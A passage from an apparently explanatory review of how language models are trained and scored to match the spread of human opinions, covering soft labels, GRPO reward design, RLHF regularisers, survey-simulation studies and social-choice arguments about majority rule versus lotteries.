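| One vote per image, redrawn on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |

The first two rows do not differ significantly. Random labels can help training by discouraging overconfidence, so the researchers also tested for this effect by swapping the human distributions between images before drawing votes. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance, so the votes help only when they are drawn from the image's own distribution.

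The equivalence holds on average, and a real dataset may be too small for the averaging to work. When the researchers kept each drawn vote for 50 passes before replacing it, the log loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. Training lasted 200 passes, so the model saw only four votes per image, each repeated often enough to memorize. A developer with one vote per question needs many questions or has to stop training early.

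When each item has a few votes, training the model on them one at a time may work better than averaging them first. With five votes per image, the log loss was 0.565 for single votes and 0.586 for averaged votes. With ten, it was 0.537 and 0.579. All 12 such comparisons favoured single votes, but each used only five training runs, and none is significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

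### Full shares against majority labels

Researchers call the full set of shares a *soft label* and a single class a *hard label*. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models, using either soft labels or the majority label. They used ChaosNLI, the POPQUORN politeness ratings, and the more ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H.

| | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | Divergence, majority | Divergence, soft |
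|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels significantly reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares on every dataset, and accuracy either rose or did not change significantly. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but their own figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

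The trained models were still poor at recognizing which items divide people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of a model's prediction and the entropy of the human labels more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

Soft labels seem to help accuracy most on ambiguous items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) first corrected the labels of handwritten digits by majority vote and then replaced them with soft labels. On a set of ambiguous digits, switching to soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 points for every type of model, even though accuracy was scored against the most common human label. The gain was much smaller on ordinary digits. A plausible reason is that majority labels make items with close votes and clear-cut items count as equally good examples of their class,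 which matters only if the dataset has many items with close votes.

### Why a shared reward teaches nothing

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

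A reward based on how far a group's answers are from the population shares cannot teach the model calibrated spread if every answer in the group gets the same score. Each reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues confirmed this in a short trial in which the model did not change.

They then split 256 answers into four subgroups of 64, scored each subgroup by its total variation distance from the target and compared the scores. This gives a poor signal because all 64 answers in a subgroup get the same credit, including those that made its distribution worse. The score also has the small-panel problem described earlier, so for some targets the model can improve its expected score by never giving the rarest answers. After training, the typical distance on most of the training targets was 0.55, the same as before.

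### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues solve the problem by giving each answer its own reward, which depends on the rest of the group. If the model samples answer i, the reward is

2 × (pᵢ − fᵢ),

where pᵢ is the answer's target share and fᵢ is the fraction of the *other* samples that gave the same answer. They call this the *witness advantage*, after the "witness function" in statistics that marks where two distributions differ.

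Suppose the model answers the worked question five times, with four "agree" and one "disagree". Each "agree" matches three of the other four answers, so its reward is 2 × (0.45 − 0.75) = −0.60. The "disagree" matches none, so its reward is 2 × (0.35 − 0) = 0.70. GRPO subtracts the average reward, −0.34, which gives each "agree" an advantage of −0.26 and the "disagree" an advantage of 1.04. Training therefore makes "disagree" more common and "agree" less common, even though "agree" is the most popular answer in the population. A reward for matching the majority label would have made "agree" more common.

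On average, the other samples give answer i with probability qᵢ, so the expected reward is 2(pᵢ − qᵢ). Now take the squared distance between the model and the population,

D = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Moving a small probability ε from answer 3 to answer 1 reduces D by 2ε(p₁ − q₁) − 2ε(p₃ − q₃), to first order. This is ε times the difference between the two answers' expected rewards. Moving probability in small steps towards answers with higher expected rewards therefore lowers D, the divergence associated with the Brier score. The witness advantage shrinks as the model gives an answer more often and reaches zero at the answer's population share, whereas the reward for matching a respondent stays at pᵢ.

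The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues tried a reward based only on whether an answer was too common or too rare. It worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the typical distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. With 64 samples, an outcome with a target share of 0.001 looks too rare whenever no other sample gives it, so training keeps raising its probability to about 0.011.

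### What subtracting the average does

The proof that training follows D applies to the rewards before GRPO subtracts their average. Subtracting the average is harmless when an answer's reward depends only on that answer. Here, each answer also changes the average by changing the rewards of the answers that match it.

The effect is easiest to see with two samples. If they match, f is 1 for both; if they differ, it is 0 for both. The repetition penalty is therefore the same for both samples, and subtracting the average removes it. Only the difference between the two answers' population shares remains, so training collapses onto the population's most common answer.

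The bias shrinks as the groups get larger. Arabi and colleagues' formula gives a best response on the worked question of about (0.51, 0.13, 0.36) with four samples and (0.452, 0.198, 0.350) with the 64 they used.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, tested the two-sample case on GlobalOpinionQA with a 9-billion-parameter model. They predicted beforehand that GRPO would make the model collapse onto the majority answer and end up further from people's answers than the untrained model. GRPO raised the squared distance from 0.20 to 0.49, close to the one-answer model's 0.465 on the worked question. Their corrected method reduced it to 0.08.

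The correction credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. This also fixes an error that would remain even with very large groups. Gao and colleagues used the reward 2pᵢ − fᵢ, whose average over a group is highest at the population shares. But if each answer is credited with only its own reward, training doesn't account for how repeating an answer lowers the reward of its matches. The best response on the worked question would then be about (0.57, 0.07, 0.37), however large the group. The witness advantage avoids this because it counts the repetition twice, once for the answer and once for its matches.

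A developer can therefore choose a reward that is maximized by matching the population's shares and still train a collapsed model, because the algorithm's routine noise reduction changes the objective.

### Results and costs

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to draw from distributions described in the prompt, such as a biased coin. They compared training with the witness advantage to cross-entropy training on the same targets. The table gives the typical total variation distance, minus the average distance for a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. The first two rows exclude one family of distributions with many rare outcomes.

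| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions used in training | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Instruction-following test (IFEval) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Training with cross-entropy fitted familiar distributions better, but the model lost much of its general ability. The comparison isn't quite fair to cross-entropy, since that run had no penalty for moving away from the starting model and used a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which a lighter version of the training did little damage.

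They also tried rewarding varied answers without reference to the target, which raised the distance on the training distributions from 0.477 to 0.663. This fits the earlier point that more varied answers do not by themselves improve the score.

In a second experiment, the model trained on draws from urns and on GlobalOpinionQA questions. The prompts listed the share of people who chose each answer. The distance on new opinion questions fell from 0.26 to 0.03, and on a task about book preferences that was not in the training data it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. The model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points. The model learned to sample from shares it had been given, which would help a researcher who already has the survey results and wants simulated respondents.

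The distance still fell, from 0.31 to 0.11, when the researchers removed the shares from the prompt. That test pooled opinion questions with questions about urns whose contents the model could count, so it is hard to tell how much the model learned about opinions.

Reinforcement learning also can't make an answer more common unless the model already gives it sometimes. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split, its probabilities implied that the rarer answer would come up about once in 2.5 million calls. A group of 64 samples would almost always contain identical answers with identical rewards, which would provide no training signal. Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because the labels supply the missing answer. A badly collapsed model therefore probably needs some supervised training before reinforcement learning.

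### The matching regulariser

RLHF has its own route to the shares, because a good reward model already contains the raters' split and only the next stage distorts it. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus of −ln qᵢ for giving answer i, so that training maximizes

Σ qᵢ(rᵢ − ln qᵢ).

Rare answers earn a larger bonus. The optimal model then gives two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂ odds of e^(r₁ − r₂), which are the raters' odds if the reward model is accurate. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, these odds don't depend on the starting model, and no β sharpens them. If the raters split 60 to 40, a model that starts at 90 to 10 ends at 60 to 40. Even a split as close as 51 to 49 is preserved. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among bonuses that depend only on an answer's probability, this is the only one that makes the model match the raters' odds, apart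 from additions that don't affect the optimum.

Up to a constant, the objective is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, p), where q is the model's distribution and p is the population's. Singh and colleagues advise against using the divergence in this direction, claiming that for population shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is lowest when the model's distribution is (1, 0, 0). This is a mistake, since the divergence is 0.51 there and 0 when the model's distribution matches the shares.

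Dropping the starting model can make free text less natural. The usual penalty also keeps the text readable, and without it the bonus applies to every possible string of words, nearly all of them gibberish. Xiao and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower for more natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model, it was about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 with the new bonus. For Llama-2-7B, the increase was much smaller, from 5.5 to 7.2.

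Their remedy keeps the bonus for responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalizes the rest. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this version cut the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models were still far from matching those preferences. Because the divergence is calculated against the reward model, it doesn't show whether the reward model itself misjudges how people divide.

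### Proper scores on questions with correct answers

Most of the other recent work on rewarding distributions concerns questions with correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities, as in the Brier score. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the symptoms, the model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses out of three, compared with 0.65 for three samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis and a probability. The accuracy of the first diagnosis was lower, at 43% compared with 55%.

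Those probabilities estimate the chance that an answer is correct. If the squared error were measured against a randomly chosen respondent's answer rather than the correct one, it would be lowest on average when the probabilities matched the population's shares. That would train the percentages the model states, but its own answers could still vary less than the population's.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) splits the chance that a sampled answer to a maths problem is correct into two equally weighted parts, the Brier score (written so that higher is better) and the chance that two samples agree. The second part rewards the model for concentrating on any answer, right or wrong, so Fan's method removes it for about the first 80% of training and then gradually restores it. Fan has tested the method only in simulations, where it made the model less likely to lose correct answers that were not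 its most common ones.

During the first phase, the reward for an answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, minus the answer's frequency among the other samples. If we again replace the correct answer with a random respondent's, the average reward is pᵢ − fᵢ, half the witness advantage. A developer could therefore use individual votes in reinforcement learning too, but the rewards would be noisier.

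### Questions nobody has been asked

All these methods need human answers to the training questions. A strictly proper objective guarantees the right distribution only for questions the model can tell apart. When it can't tell questions apart, its best response is an average of their shares. The only way to find out whether the model can match a new question to the right shares is to test it.

In one of the strongest tests, Suh and colleagues trained models with log loss on demographic groups' answers to 3,229 Pew questions, then evaluated them on OpinionQA, which covers other topics, and on questions from a different survey organisation.

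| Average Wasserstein distance | OpinionQA | Other organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Redrawn human sample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The model was about a quarter of the way from the uniform model to the human baseline before training, and around 60% of the way after it. The gain was no smaller on the other organisation's questions, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned Pew's style. Both surveys are public, though, so the model's earlier training data may have included reports of some of the results.

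Part of such a gain can come from flatter answers alone. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on most of OpinionQA and reduced its Wasserstein distance on the remaining questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Applying a single temperature to every question achieved more than half of that improvement, reducing the original model's average distance to 0.17 without teaching it anything about particular questions.

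Jo also trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others. Nearly every combination improved, and the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. That seems likely, but spreading probability more evenly across the answers would also produce some improvement almost everywhere. Comparing the gain for each pair of topics with the gain from a temperature adjustment would distinguish the two effects.

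The side effects were hard to predict. Training on OpinionQA lowered the model's general knowledge scores. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised them, but the model then told jokes without punchlines.

New questions also seem harder than new populations. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that trained models did slightly worse on questions they hadn't seen than on countries they hadn't seen.

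*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes predicting the answers to a wholly new question from improving an estimate after collecting a few answers. The second use is safer because the researcher can check the model against those answers, but with enough of them the model would be unnecessary. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues' best model was about three times as far from the survey results as a redrawn human sample. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a new poll about a ninth the size of the original would have come roughly as close as the model.

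## What each score takes alignment to mean

Training can move a model towards the population's shares, but whether it should depends on what the model is for. A developer who picks a score partly decides this, because the model that scores best is one that does a particular job.

| Score | Best response | Idea of alignment | Use it suits | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | Any distribution with the mode on top | A chooser bound by plurality rule | Picking one label or action for everyone | The size of the minority makes no difference |
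| Match rate | Always the mode | A best guess at one unknown person | Predicting a single stranger's answer | Opinion collapse |
| Log loss, Brier score | The population shares | An informant about a population, or a stand-in for it | Forecasting or simulating a survey | Copying people's mistakes along with their opinions |
| Wasserstein distance from the full shares | The population shares | The same, with near answers counted as partly right | Answers on an ordered scale | Misleading results if the answers have no real order |

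Under *plurality rule*, the option with the most votes wins, whatever the margin. Majority accuracy doesn't depend on the margin either, so it suits a model that has to make one choice for everybody.

The match rate suits the narrower job of guessing individual answers. If a survey company loses one person's answer to the worked question, its best guess is "agree". But if it loses a thousand answers and enters "agree" for all of them, it will record unanimous agreement when about 550 of those people chose something else.

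Log loss and the Brier score suit a model that describes a population. The model can be an informant, which states the share of people who give each answer, or a stand-in, which answers as a randomly chosen member of the population would. If 35% of the population disagrees, 35% of the stand-in's answers are "disagree". Both have the same distribution and the same score, but most objections to copying a population apply only to the stand-in.

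The Wasserstein distance adds a judgement about which mistakes are worse. It implies that someone who disagrees is better represented by "neutral" than by "agree". That seems right for most agreement scales, though a person with strong views might not feel well represented by either.

### The case for the most common answer

Often a model has to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment from a platform. If 70% of people find a comment toxic, a moderation model that matched this split would remove 70% of identical copies, and two users who posted the same words would get different decisions 42% of the time. Most people would call that unfair, whether or not they found the comment toxic.

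Predictability matters in conversation too. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue for models that reflect a wider range of human views, but they accept that randomness is unwelcome where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour, for example in customer support.

They also concede that a model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. If 2% of people endorse violence against some group, a matching model that answered a million questions on the subject would endorse it about 20,000 times, while a model that always gave the most common answer never would.

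The mode gives this protection only while the harmful view isn't the most common one. If 55% of people held it, a model that matches the distribution would express it in 55% of its replies, and a model that gives the mode would express it in all of them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting a matching model to answers that count as reasonable. A developer could put the same restriction on a model that gives the mode, so the danger of harmful views is a reason to filter either model's answers. Somebody then has to decide what the filter removes, and knowing how many people hold each view isn't enough to decide that.

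### Outnumbered on every question

Suppose a population answers ten yes-or-no questions and splits 60 to 40 on each. A model that always gives the more common answer agrees with people 60% of the time on average, but how fair this is depends on who is in the 40% minority on each question.

Suppose people split 60/40 on each of ten questions, and a model always gives the majority answer. If each person's answers are independent from one question to the next, the average person is in the majority on six of the ten questions, and only about one person in 10,000 is in the minority on all ten. But if the same 40% are in the minority every time, the model never gives their answer and always gives everyone else's. Majority accuracy is 1 and the match rate is 0.60 in both cases, because the shares on each question are the same.

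When people split 60/40, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the majority 100% of the time and never agrees with a persistent minority. If it instead samples answers in proportion to the human shares, it agrees with the majority 60% of the time and the minority 40% of the time. Each side's rate moves by 40 points, but the majority has more people, so average agreement falls from 60% to 52%.

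In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) works through the same trade-off with three voters, two of whom prefer one option. Majority rule satisfies two-thirds of them, while a lottery with chances proportional to the votes satisfies five-ninths on average. Brandt credits the lottery with avoiding the "tyranny of the majority", but warns that it can produce a result most people oppose.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose judging AI systems as if they were voting rules. One of their tests is whether a system disregards some group over a long series of decisions. They describe a proportionality standard under which a group with 40% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. A system that always sides with the majority fails this standard when the same people are repeatedly in the minority, while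 one that samples answers in proportion to their share of support meets it on average.

The model could also pass without a lottery, by siding with the majority on six of the ten questions and with the minority on the other four, preferably the four that the minority cares about most. Average agreement would again be 52%. Bachmann and colleagues say that a fair mechanism would ideally take into account how strongly people feel about each question.

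None of the scores in the table would reward this arrangement. Its majority accuracy is 0.6, and its total variation distance from the shares averages 0.48, against 0.40 for always giving the majority answer. Scores that treat each question separately can't measure fairness across questions, so the persistent minority is a good argument against always giving the most common answer but a weaker one for matching the shares on every question.

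The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. When a platform always removes a group's comments, it is clear what the group loses. It is less clear what people lose when a chatbot never expresses their opinion, particularly if it describes that opinion fairly when they ask.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Sampling from the population shares is the same as *random dictatorship*, a procedure from *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Everyone writes down a favourite option, and one ballot drawn at random decides. On the worked question, this procedure picks "agree" with probability 0.45, "neutral" with 0.20 and "disagree" with 0.35, as the matching model does.

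Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which rules for turning people's rankings into probabilities never give a voter a reason to lie. Plurality rule does give voters a reason to lie. Suppose the 20% who are neutral all prefer "disagree" to "agree". If they vote honestly, "agree" wins with 45%. If they vote for "disagree" instead, it wins by 55% to 45%. A single voter has the same incentive when the vote is close enough.

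When an official draws a single ballot from a hat, voters have no reason to name anyone but their true favourite, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result.

Gibbard proved that every rule with this property is a mixture of two types. In one, a single voter has all the influence, and in the other, the result always comes from a fixed pair of options. If the rule must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other option, fixed pairs are excluded when there are three or more options, since everyone might prefer a third option to both. A rule with one influential voter must then pick that voter's first choice. The only rules left choose a voter at random and pick that voter's first choice. If every voter is equally likely to be chosen, each option's probability is the share of the population that ranks it first.

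Supporters of matching could cite this theorem, but Gibbard considered it a negative result and called all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Brandt is more positive, noting that the version with equal chances is very fair and that people use it to assign objects.

The theorem also addresses the worry that people will misstate their views for tactical reasons, which hardly arises with surveys. Pew's respondents had no such reason, because they were not voting on what a chatbot would tell people. Respondents might have one if a company announced that a public consultation would set its model's answers.

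A bigger problem is that drawing a ballot from a hat uses only people's first choices. Suppose half the public wants a chatbot to argue for one side of an issue and half wants it to argue for the other. Each person values their own side's reply at 1, the opposing reply at 0 and a balanced reply at 0.9. Drawing a ballot gives everyone an expected value of 0.5. The balanced reply would give everyone 0.9, but it is never drawn because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard shows that with three or more options, the only rule that avoids all such losses and never rewards lying is an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides.

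Supporters of the mode can also cite a theorem. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proved that majority voting is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions: it always produces a result, which may be a tie; it treats all voters alike; it treats both options alike; and if the vote is tied, one voter moving towards an option makes that option win.

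May's theorem doesn't extend to plurality rule with three options, and on the worked question, majority votes between pairs of answers can choose a different answer from the mode. Suppose people prefer answers closer to their own on the scale. "Neutral" then beats "agree" by 55 to 45, because everyone who disagrees prefers "neutral" to "agree", and it beats "disagree" by 65 to 35. This makes "neutral" the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a pairwise vote, although it has the fewest first choices. It is also the median, the answer that minimizes the average Wasserstein distance to individual respondents.

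May's theorem also gives no reason to prefer majority voting to a lottery that draws one vote at random. Such a lottery treats voters alike and options alike, and every extra vote raises an option's chance of winning. The theorem excludes it only because it considers just those rules that declare a winner or a tie. The theorem also concerns one decision at a time, so it gives no protection to a group that loses all ten decisions. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that treating voters equally is always right for AI, because a system may affect some people far more than others.

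### One view for each user

Brandt notes that the probabilities in a lottery can also be read as shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget. Everyone then gets part of what they want, and there is no risk of a result that most people oppose. A simulated survey is similar, because the researcher sees all the answers together. If she draws 1,000 from the matching model, about 450 agree, 200 are neutral and 350 disagree. A simulation therefore needs calibrated spread.

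The model represents the public accurately across all its conversations, but each chatbot user sees only one sampled answer. About 35 users in 100 would get "disagree", with no sign that most people had answered differently.

Wagner and Abend make this point in *Express Your Doubts* with the question "Is Earth flat or round?" They imagine a model that matches a 2022 survey of American adults by answering "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" 10% of the time. The model would confidently assert that the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. They stress that sampling hides disagreement even where every opinion is legitimate, because each reply gives only one.

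They also object that a population can be wrong. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in it. Ordinary text is an even worse guide, since people tend to write about what is unusual and some groups write far more than others. A well-designed survey can correct for the unequal representation of groups, but it would still record people's false beliefs.

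Switching to the mode doesn't solve this problem. A model that gives the most common answer is right about the Earth, but always wrong on factual questions that most people get wrong. For factual questions, the population is the wrong reference whichever score a developer uses. The difficult cases mix fact and value. Whether a policy is fair is a matter of opinion, but people's opinions often rest on beliefs about what the policy does, some of which are false.

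Even on matters of pure opinion, someone has to choose which population to compare the model with. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should represent, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each response.

A good overall match can hide large errors within groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts that half of all people choose A, so its total variation distance is zero from the whole population but 0.6 from each group.

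The distance between the human and model distributions can be small even when the model leaves out an opinion. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A developer who considers such omissions serious should prefer log loss, which is infinite here, to the Brier score, which is only 0.02 higher than if the model had matched the human split exactly.

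### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching the shares is only one of three ways to respect a divided public that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish. A *distributionally pluralistic* model is as likely to give each answer as the population is. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers together. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

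Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. A distributional model gives the three answers at those rates. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, gives a reply that follows from that priority. An Overton model describes all three positions to everyone.

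Sorensen and colleagues suspected that common alignment methods reduce distributional alignment. They compared base models with tuned versions from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families, using international opinion questions and a personality questionnaire. The tuned versions were further from people's answers in every comparison but one. For the larger of the two Llama 2 models, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' opinions was 0.37 before tuning and 0.53 after. The researchers call this initial evidence, and some of the gap may come from base models' flat predictions.

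We can score steerable pluralism with familiar tools in many cases. If the perspective belongs to a group, we can measure the distance between the model's prediction and the group's answer shares. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether this distance falls when the prompt names the group. Suppose a group splits 70 to 30, and the model predicts 50 to 50 by default and 95 to 5 when the prompt names the group. The distance rises from 0.20 to 0.25 because the prediction moved in the right direction but went too far. If the perspective is an ethical theory that gives one clear verdict, ordinary accuracy is enough.

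Neither accuracy nor a distance between distributions can score Overton pluralism, because accuracy requires one right answer, a distance requires frequencies, and an Overton reply is a set of views. Wu and Bodhwani instead measure *coverage*, the fraction of people's views that the reply includes, and *validity*, the fraction of the reply's views that people hold. A reply that described two of the three positions on car-free streets and invented another would score two-thirds on both.

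These measures ignore how many people hold each view. A reply that gives all three views equal space scores 1 on coverage and validity whether the public splits 50, 30 and 20 percent or 98, 1 and 1 percent. In the second case, it would badly mislead the reader. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has, which requires knowing the population shares.

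They also accept that one model may not be able to satisfy every definition. An Overton model might give every user the same balanced reply, and a researcher who sorted those replies into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" could well label them all "neutral". On the worked question, the total variation distance would then be 0.80, worse than the one-answer model's 0.55, and the model that told each user most about the disagreement would look like an extreme case of opinion collapse.

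Researchers have tested Overton pluralism much less than the other two. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic goal and the people who defined success. These contained 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and 4 of Overton pluralism. The counts describe only the works they selected, not the whole field. The gap may be partly because free text is hard to score against a set of views.

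### Stating the shares and acting on a separate rule

A model can describe what the public believes without imitating it. Instead of having the model answer "flat" or "round" at random, Wagner and Abend propose that it say most people believe the Earth is round, but a sizeable minority believes it is flat despite the scientific evidence. Every user then gets the same information, and none is told with confidence that the Earth is flat.

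That reply is still odd, because the user asked about the Earth, not public opinion. The model should just answer that the Earth is round. Stating the shares works better when opinion is the subject. A reply that 45% of people agree, 20% are neutral and 35% disagree tells the user more than any single answer could.

When the model also has to act, its developer can choose a rule for acting and defend it separately from the model's estimates. For example, a platform with a 20% threshold would remove a comment that the model estimates 30% of people find toxic. The platform can publish that threshold, apply it to every copy of the comment and change it without retraining the model. Another platform could use the same estimate but follow the majority and leave the comment up.

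Wu and Bodhwani recommend this separation because knowing the public's opinions doesn't settle what a system ought to do about them. A system that forecasts opinion should match the real distribution, but a tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more space.

The share of people who prefer each reply is often too little information for choosing a rule, because it doesn't show how much people care. Suppose 60% of people rate one reply 10 out of 10 and the rest rate it 2, while everyone rates another reply 6. The first reply has the higher average, 6.8, but the second is better for the people who are worst off. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas with an adjustable parameter for inequality aversion, whose settings range from maximizing the average rating to maximizing the lowest one. To use such a formula, a developer needs people's ratings of the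 replies as well as the share who prefer each.

The developer also has to test the model's actions against the chosen rule, since a score for the stated shares doesn't cover them.

### How one person's answers go together

A model could give the right shares for every question in a survey, so that every distance computed question by question is zero, and still not capture how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to both of two questions and the other 40% answer no to both. If a researcher draws simulated answers to each question separately, 36% of the simulated people say yes to both, 16% say no to both and 48% say yes to one and no to the other, which no real person does.

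The error would also understate how many people are consistently in the minority. In the real population, 40% of people are outnumbered on both questions, compared with only 16% in the simulated one.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the links between answers to different questions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. To simulate each group, they told Phi-3, a small model, to answer as a member of the group. They also tried a version of Phi-3 trained on posts from a Reddit forum for that group, such as one where people put questions to Germans. They drew 500 answers to each question.

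The Reddit-trained versions were closer to people's real answers for eight of the ten groups when judged one question at a time. Williams and colleagues then calculated, for each pair of questions with ordered answers, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They compared the resulting pattern of correlations with the human pattern. The prompted model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 between the two patterns against 0.09 for the trained versions. When they combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the correlation was 0.24 for the prompted model and −0.02 for the trained versions.

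Both results are very poor. The patterns in two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.999, while shuffling the groups' average answers reduced the correlation to about zero. The reversal between the two methods is less certain, because the trained versions' correlations for individual questions were closer in size to the human ones, even though the prompted model had the better overall pattern.

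The test also measured differences between groups, not how one person's answers relate to each other. Each correlation used only ten group averages, and the researchers drew every answer separately, so no simulated person answered two questions. The results come from one small model, and larger ones may do better. But the study shows that a method can improve the match on individual questions without learning how opinions cluster.

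Williams and colleagues suggest having the model complete the whole survey as one person, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. Log loss can score such a model unchanged, by treating a respondent's full set of answers as a single outcome. The loss on the full set is the sum of the losses on each answer given the answers before it. In the example with two questions, a model that predicts the correct shares for each question but treats the answers as independent has an average loss of 1.35 nats. A model that also predicts that the same people say yes to both has half that loss, 0.67 nats, because a person's first answer determines the second.
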